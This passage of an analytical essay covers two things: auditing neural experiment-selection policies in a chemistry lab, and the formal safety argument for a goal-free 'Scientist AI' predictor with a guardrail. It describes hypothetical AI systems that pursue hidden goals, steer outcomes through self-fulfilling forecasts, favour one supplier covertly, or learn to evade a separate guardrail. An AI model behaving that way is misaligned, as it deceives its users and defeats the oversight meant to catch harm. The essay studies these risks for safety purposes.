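| Comparison with a reference rule | Only if the reference is the stated rule | Not without results | Shows where to look |
| Hard limits on experiments | Yes, for the limits | No | No, but they restrict what it could do |
| Random choice with logged probabilities | Yes, over many draws | Yes, slowly | Gives more evidence to search |
| Replacement by a readable formula | Yes | In simulation | Not inside the formula |

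The auditor computes expected improvement for every candidate and records how far the network's pick falls below the highest value. A large gap may have a good reason, since MetaBO's first experiment on the low bump would have failed this test but led straight to the peak. The auditor can therefore ask the developer to explain each large gap before the chemist runs the reaction. But a network that agrees with the formula 95% of the time still chooses differently in about five of every 100 reactions, and those five may be enough for whatever purpose the network serves.

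He can also change one input at a time. If two candidates have the same forecast and differ only in who supplies the ligand, swapping the suppliers shouldn't change the network's choice. This test takes no laboratory time, but it could miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. If one situation in 10,000 triggers the behavior, he needs to test about 30,000 random situations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Even that won't help if the network can distinguish his invented data from a real campaign.

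Bogunovic and Krause compare policies as the results come in. Each policy starts with a claimed limit on its regret. A controlling program divides the rounds among the policies and drops any whose rewards fall further behind the others' than its claimed limit and the noise would allow. A laboratory could use this method to compare a learned policy with a standard formula. However, the method's guarantee assumes that every round offers a fresh random set of candidates, which does not happen in a single campaign.

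An auditor can check hard limits without understanding the network. A short program can refuse any reaction above 80 °C or any solvent that isn't on an approved list, and the auditor can read and test that program completely. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a safety argument for a neural network must always rest on an outer device with a veto. He compares the network to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge unexplained table, so that passing 120 tests shows only that it works for those 120.

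This claim is too strong for average failure rates. If the auditor draws 59 situations at random from those the policy will face and finds no failures, he can be 95% confident that the policy fails in fewer than 5% of them, without any theory of how the policy works. Worden is right about failures too rare to show up in a sample, and about situations unlike the ones tested. A veto covers both if its limits are well chosen. But a policy can serve a hidden purpose within the limits, for example by favoring one supplier's ligands. It could also combine several permitted steps into something the person who wrote the limits would have forbidden.

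If the policy chooses partly at random, the program should record each candidate's probability of being chosen in every round. The auditor can then compare these probabilities with the choices made. If the logged probability of running a copper catalyst is 10% in each of 200 rounds, the auditor should find about 20 such runs, give or take eight. Finding 35 would be strong evidence that the log is false or that someone interfered with the draws.

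He can also learn much more about the policy from the full record than from its choices alone. With 1,000 candidates and 100 rounds, he has 100,000 probabilities to check for an unexplained preference, including those for reactions that the chemist never ran. The record can also be used for single-step estimates of another policy's value, but those require measured yields, so they come too late to prevent the first poor choices.

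The laboratory can also distill the network, which means fitting a simple formula to its choices. The result might be the predicted mean plus a number of standard deviations that falls from 2.5 to 1 as the budget runs out. Suppose this formula makes the same choice as the network in 94% of 10,000 simulated situations. It doesn't explain the network's choices in the other 6%, which are the ones an auditor would most want to understand.

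The formula is more useful as a replacement for the network. If the chemist runs only the formula, the auditor can recompute every choice, and the network's behavior in the other 6% of situations no longer matters. The chemist may lose some performance, but she can measure the loss with paired campaigns in simulation. If the two do about equally well there, she has little reason to keep the network.

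## How much does checkable prediction add to the safety case for a goal-free scientific system?

The safety case for Scientist AI depends mainly on how its developers train the predictor, and held-out scores reveal little about that. Scores do help test whether the predictor's beliefs about danger match the world, which the formal argument leaves open.

The argument in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues concerns one risk, that training gives the predictor a goal nobody chose and the predictor then distorts its answers to pursue it. LawZero, the group's nonprofit, describes the argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger systems that use the predictor to act.

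### From a fixed dataset to a bound

The developers start with a fixed set of records. Because much of what people write is false, the developers attribute each written claim to its source. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain website made this claim on a certain date. Only measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations count as facts, and the predictor has to infer whether the attributed claims are true. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the project, that a large amount of flat-Earth text would then teach the predictor about the people who write it, not about the shape of the Earth.

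The training target is the Bayesian posterior. Computing it exactly would mean starting with a prior over possible causal explanations, giving more weight to those that explain the records well, and averaging their answers to any question. There are too many explanations to do this exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. Its training loss measures how far its answers are from the posterior and is zero only if they match exactly.

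Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that it never rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor for what its deployed answers bring about. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing among saved versions of the predictor by their errors after release. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Formally, training must treat a predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike, where the shuffle rearranges future outcomes but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss is one example.

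After training, a guardrail screens the predictor's answers. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the estimated rise reaches a set limit, the guardrail withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even after this screening, would together raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a separate overall limit. They calculate this combined rise from the posterior.

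Their theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose we group randomly initialized networks into narrow bands by their loss, before any training. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises any band's dangerous fraction. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

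The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average of these fractions, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band, so it can't exceed the same limit. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. If C_bad were a billion in the example, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing. The safety claim therefore also depends on the assumption that C_bad × R_shell is small.

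### Are the two factors small?

Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) uses Go to explain why R_shell should be small. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Similarly, a predictor pursuing a difficult harmful goal would have to give many wrong answers in just the right pattern.

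Good Go moves are rare, but programs trained to win find them all the time. Similarly, the rarity of dangerous predictors protects people only if training gives no signal that leads toward them, so the argument also needs consequence invariance. Even then, C_bad could be large by accident if dangerous predictors share some feature that training favors for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues accept this possibility and give reasons to expect the effect to be limited, but they don't prove it.

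One proposed test of the claim that R_shell is small is to create many predictors from independent random starts, sort them by loss, and have red teams search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it. If 300 randomly drawn predictors include no dangerous one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the dangerous fraction is still about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million predictors, none of them dangerous.

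Sampling is even harder than this suggests because R_shell refers to untrained networks, which almost never have losses as low as trained ones. Ordinary random draws would therefore miss the loss bands where trained predictors end up. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that sample unlikely states. To examine C_bad, they suggest comparing networks with similar loss to see whether the quantities the training algorithm uses, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous. If so, training could be favoring dangerous predictors without any explicit reward.

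The argument also assumes that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail. A limit on each answer doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the limit is a rise of 0.01 in log-odds and the guardrail releases 1,000 answers that each come just under it. If the rises add together, they total almost 10, enough to raise the probability of harm from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone deploying the system must check or assume that this doesn't happen.

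The auditor needed only forecasts and measured yields to score the chemist's surrogate, but he would need more evidence to check these premises. Bengio and colleagues write that consequence-invariant training is difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior, though they think developers can design a training objective that is consequence-invariant by definition. The auditor would therefore need the training code, the origin of every record, and a log of how the developers chose among versions.

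### What does a held-out score test?

A held-out score compares forecasts with actual outcomes, while the theorem compares them with the posterior. Suppose a new reaction overheats 20% of the time, but the records contain so little about it that the posterior probability of overheating is 2%. A predictor that outputs 2% is honest in the paper's sense. The theorem also uses the posterior to assess harm, so it doesn't count this error as a danger.

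An auditor could find this mistake by running twenty trials in a sealed vessel. If the 2% figure were right, the chance of three or more trials overheating would be less than 1%. At the true rate of 20%, the chance is 79%. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards. In this case, a small set of scored forecasts adds evidence that the formal argument can't provide.

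The auditor can't infer from a good score that the predictor is close to the posterior, since nobody can compute the posterior to check. A good score doesn't tighten the main bound either. R_shell and C_bad are worst cases over all the loss bands, so the same bound applies to accurate and poor predictors. The paper also contains a simpler result for the limit of unlimited training, where the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be. Accuracy matters for that result, but the paper offers the result as a fallback because it doesn't cover predictors that are still some distance from the posterior.

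Scoring also needs an outcome that someone can measure. A thermometer can show whether a reaction overheated, but we may learn whether a chatbot's reply harmed someone only from what that person later reports. In that case, a predictor that forecasts reports of harm would score as well as one that forecasts harm itself. When an audience member asked which part of the program might be hardest, Bengio named a problem of this kind, that the meaning of a statement inside the predictor might drift from its ordinary meaning. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but can't rule it out, and suggests designing tests for it.

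### Rare errors

Suppose a predictor gives a 1% chance of a hazard when the true chance is 50%, but does so on only one query in 10,000. On such a query, its expected log loss is too high by

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats

That is 0.00016 nats averaged over all queries. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across queries, the auditor needs about 38 million scored queries before the excess reaches two standard errors, even if he knows exactly what an error-free predictor would score. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries.

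An auditor who knew which kind of question the predictor gets wrong would need far fewer queries. If he asked ten such questions, two or more hazards would occur 99% of the time, compared with 0.4% if the 1% forecasts were right. It would also help to compare the predictor with a rival that was right about these cases. The two would agree on the other 9,999 of every 10,000 queries, so most of the noise would cancel, and about 120,000 random queries would be enough. However, the auditor may not have such a rival, and he can't choose the right ten questions unless he already suspects the error.

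Bengio and colleagues mainly reply that an isolated error isn't enough to cause the kind of harm they consider. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies to each, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of predictors with similar loss made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the number illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

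Harm that requires many errors is also easier to detect, provided the errors aren't spread too thinly across queries. The table uses the same error and variation in scores as before, and assumes the auditor soon learns the outcome of every query.

| Errors the harm needs | Queries answered in total | Scored queries needed | Errors made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | about 3,800 | about 38 |
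| 10,000 | 100 million | about 38 million | about 3,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | about 3.8 billion | all 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 million | about 38 million | all 100 |

A harm that needs 10,000 errors among a million queries would show up early in the average score. If the same 10,000 errors were spread over a billion queries, or if 100 errors were enough, the harm would be done before it showed up in the score.

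### Errors with a common cause

The tiny probability in the chatbot example depends on treating the errors as independent. The same network evaluates all 10,000 replies, so one learned mistake, such as predicting that flattery never harms anyone, could produce every error without any planning by the predictor. If one in 1,000 predictors with similar loss had this flaw, the dangerous fraction would be at least one in 1,000.

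Bengio and colleagues allow for this in their appendix, where they say that dangerous predictors may be less rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which the network can change a lot with little effect on its loss. A false belief about a rarely asked question is likely to be such an error because it has little effect on the average loss, which is also why the auditor needs 38 million queries to notice it. They therefore require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm. If these made up 10% of the training queries, and the predictor got one in 100 of them wrong, the error would raise the average loss by 0.0016 nats instead of 0.00016. An auditor who used the same mix of questions would need about 380,000 queries rather than 38 million.

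The coordination can also come from outside the predictor. Suppose ten of 1,000 candidate experiments are dangerous, and the predictor independently misjudges each of these as safe with probability 1%. At least one will pass the guardrail about 10% of the time. If the dangerous experiments also have the highest predicted yields, a policy that selects permitted candidates by predicted yield will then run one. Over ten rounds with new candidates each time, the chance of this happening at least once is 63%. The predictor's errors are still independent, but the policy selects the experiments it misjudged. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover this case, because adversarial queries and the safety of larger systems built on the predictor are outside its scope.

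### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a laboratory allocates equipment according to each project's predicted chance of success. If the forecast for a project is 0.95, the project gets the best equipment and succeeds 95% of the time. If the forecast is 0.5, the same project gets ordinary equipment and succeeds half the time. Either forecast is perfectly calibrated once issued, but the expected log loss is 0.20 for the first and 0.69 for the second.

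Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that the forecast changes the outcome it predicts. The lower loss reflects a more predictable outcome, not a more successful project. A forecast of 0.05 would also score 0.20 if it led the laboratory to give the project so few resources that it succeeded only 5% of the time. Scores gathered after deployment thus favor whichever forecast makes the world more predictable, much as the paid forecaster in the earlier example gained by steering the chemist toward a reaction that nearly always failed.

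Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a predictor can steer the world with accurate forecasts. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the announced forecast, for forecasts from 0.25 to 0.75. A predictor can keep the number near 10 by announcing 0.75 whenever it is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above. The number then moves up as often as each forecast states. On those steps, the expected log loss is 0.56, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that always announces 0.5, so a proper scoring rule gives the better score to the predictor that steers.

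Consequence invariance can rule out this predictor. In the example, swapping up and down doesn't change the prior over futures. An invariant predictor must therefore push toward −10 on one side of zero as strongly as toward 10 on the other, so it can't pull the number toward 10 from everywhere. It could still hold the number near zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. In general, the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the predictor's queries can express them, neither of which the paper analyzes.

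To avoid the problem in use, the developers would train the predictor on questions of the form "If the system announced q, how likely would the event be?" Separate code would then look for a value of q that remains correct once announced. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. If several values are consistent, the code can't use accuracy to choose among them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest taking the one that commits least about the future, which would be 0.5 in the laboratory example. Bengio and colleagues also let the code choose the one with the lowest predicted harm, as long as the criterion is explicit and audited.

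### Auditing live results without training on them

Suppose the developer has two versions of the predictor, one that issues forecasts of 0.95 for such projects and one that issues forecasts of 0.5. After about seven projects, the expected difference in their average log loss reaches two standard errors. Keeping the version with the better live score would select for influence over the world, as choosing surrogates by their live scores does. This explains the ban on choosing versions by post-deployment error.

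The ban on using later observations to reward or select predictors for their effects makes auditing harder. Live outcomes show how the predictor performs on the questions people actually ask, but an audit becomes part of training as soon as the developer uses its results to decide which version to keep. Later observations may still enter a larger dataset as ordinary records for a new training run.

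Choosing once among a few versions would do little harm to a very strong guarantee. Suppose each version has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. The chance that any of ten versions is dangerous is then at most ten in a million, so the chance that the developer picks a dangerous one is no higher than that, however he chooses. This calculation no longer applies if he keeps adjusting the training method in response to live scores, because the later versions then come from a process that the original one-in-a-million bound doesn't describe.

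A laboratory could reduce the conflict by fixing a pass mark in advance and telling the training team only whether the system passed, though repeated failures and retraining would still amount to selection. It could also score sealed forecasts, which can't influence the outcome because nobody reads them until it is known. The auditor could seal forecasts only for experiments chosen without them, such as the random ones used to check a surrogate during a search, because a selection policy's forecasts determine which experiment the chemist runs.

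### When a selection policy supplies the data

In arguing for a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has designed the data collection to make the resulting posterior cause a particular effect. They consider such an attack difficult and unlikely to happen by accident, and leave it outside their analysis.

The system in their argument also doesn't seek new data. In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues describe two theories that explain all past observations equally well. Their system would average over both theories without seeking an experiment to decide between them. Bengio likewise compares the predictor to a theoretical scientist who doesn't plan experiments, and says people can later use it to plan them. The 2026 safety argument therefore doesn't analyze the effects of adding the 2025 proposal's generator of informative experiments.

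A selection policy trained on results could distort the data without anyone intending it. Suppose a compound is either safe in all ten test conditions or decomposes dangerously in three of them, and the predictor gives each possibility 50%. A policy trained for high yields picks seven of the conditions to test. In earlier campaigns, which are not in the predictor's dataset, decomposition ruined yields, so the policy has learned to avoid the conditions that cause it.

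The compound passes all seven tests. If the predictor treats the seven conditions as chosen without regard to the danger, it calculates that a dangerous compound would pass all seven only once in 120 times, and lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 0.8%. But this policy would have chosen seven harmless conditions whether or not the compound was dangerous, so the results are not evidence about the danger and the probability should still be 50%. The predictor's scores look excellent throughout because it forecast success with growing confidence and every test succeeded. Testing any one of the three remaining conditions would show whether the compound is dangerous.

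The framework of Bengio and colleagues does include variables that represent which observations someone collected. An ideal posterior could therefore discount the seven tests if its prior included a correct account of how the policy chose them. Such an account is hard to provide when the policy is a network that nobody can interpret. If the policy's choices depend only on data that the predictor also has, the problem doesn't arise in this form, because the choices carry no extra information. The predictor can still lack information about whatever the policy never tests.

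According to Bengio and colleagues, learned components that choose when to use a tool, such as a database or a simulation, should define success as lowering the predictor's training loss, not as achieving effects in the world. This rule suits a calculation that brings the predictor closer to a fixed posterior. But a laboratory experiment adds a new record, which changes the posterior itself, so the training loss doesn't measure the experiment's value.

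A policy rewarded for high yields breaks the rule because it favors some outcomes in the world over others. The predictor may still train on a fixed dataset with no reward for consequences, so the argument about its hidden goals can still apply if the other premises hold. But the laboratory can't extend that argument to the combined system, which pursues high yields and selects the data the next predictor will learn from.

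### Objections from critics

One objection is that a system that never experiments will understand less, because observed correlations often fit several causal explanations and an intervention may be the only way to tell them apart. Fornasiere and colleagues' system could stay at 50% on a question that a short experiment would settle. That gap is smaller because the system's data would include people's past experiments, and people can run more. Bengio and colleagues add that separate, audited code or human processes can gather information while the predictor stays goal-free. This answers the objection, but it moves the choice of experiments to a component that needs its own safety case.

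Worden doubts that tests of a neural network show much without a theory of how it works. He argues that the world model used to control an AI system should consist of symbolic AI or conventional software, and that it must represent the human social world as well as the physical one. The Scientist AI guardrail would cover social harms, but it doesn't meet his standard because it would be a neural network. The 2026 paper, which appeared months after Worden's draft, offers a different kind of theory, about which networks training is likely to produce rather than how any one network works. Whether that theory is enough depends on whether R_shell and C_bad are small, which testing can't confirm.

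Other critics doubt that a safe predictor would matter in practice. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, published a summary that drew several such comments. One reader argued that a system that only answers questions would lose to one that acts, in war or in business, even if both knew the same things. Another expected many people not to ask whether a plan was safe, or to go ahead despite a warning because they feared someone more reckless would get there first. Bengio agrees that technical safety isn't sufficient and calls for international agreements. He also suggests using the predictor as a guardrail for existing AI agents, so that nobody would have to give those agents up.

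Cost is another obstacle. According to Wiblin's summary, LawZero has raised about $35 million, while training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. The group plans to train small models using the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It will also fine-tune existing open models, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. An improvement in honesty or accuracy after fine-tuning would be encouraging, but it wouldn't support the claim about consequence-invariant training, because the original models learned from human text and, in many cases, from human approval.

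### Agents built from the predictor

Bengio responds to the demand for agents by proposing to build one from the predictor. In the full interview, published by 80,000 Hours, he says that developers can use the same kind of mathematics to construct an agent with similar guarantees. The system would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and choose on that basis. For the chemist, this would be a selection policy with a safety condition.

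He also argues that the same model could serve as both agent and guardrail, so that the agent wouldn't learn to evade a separate guardrail. That would remove one source of pressure on the guardrail, but the optimizer's curse would remain, because an agent that takes the action with the best forecast tends to pick one whose danger the predictor underestimates.

The theorem in the 2026 paper does not cover agents, which LawZero describes as a subject of current research. A safety argument for such an agent would have to show that the predictor's errors are limited on the actions the agent selects. A good average score does not show this, and neither does a small chance that the predictor has hidden goals.
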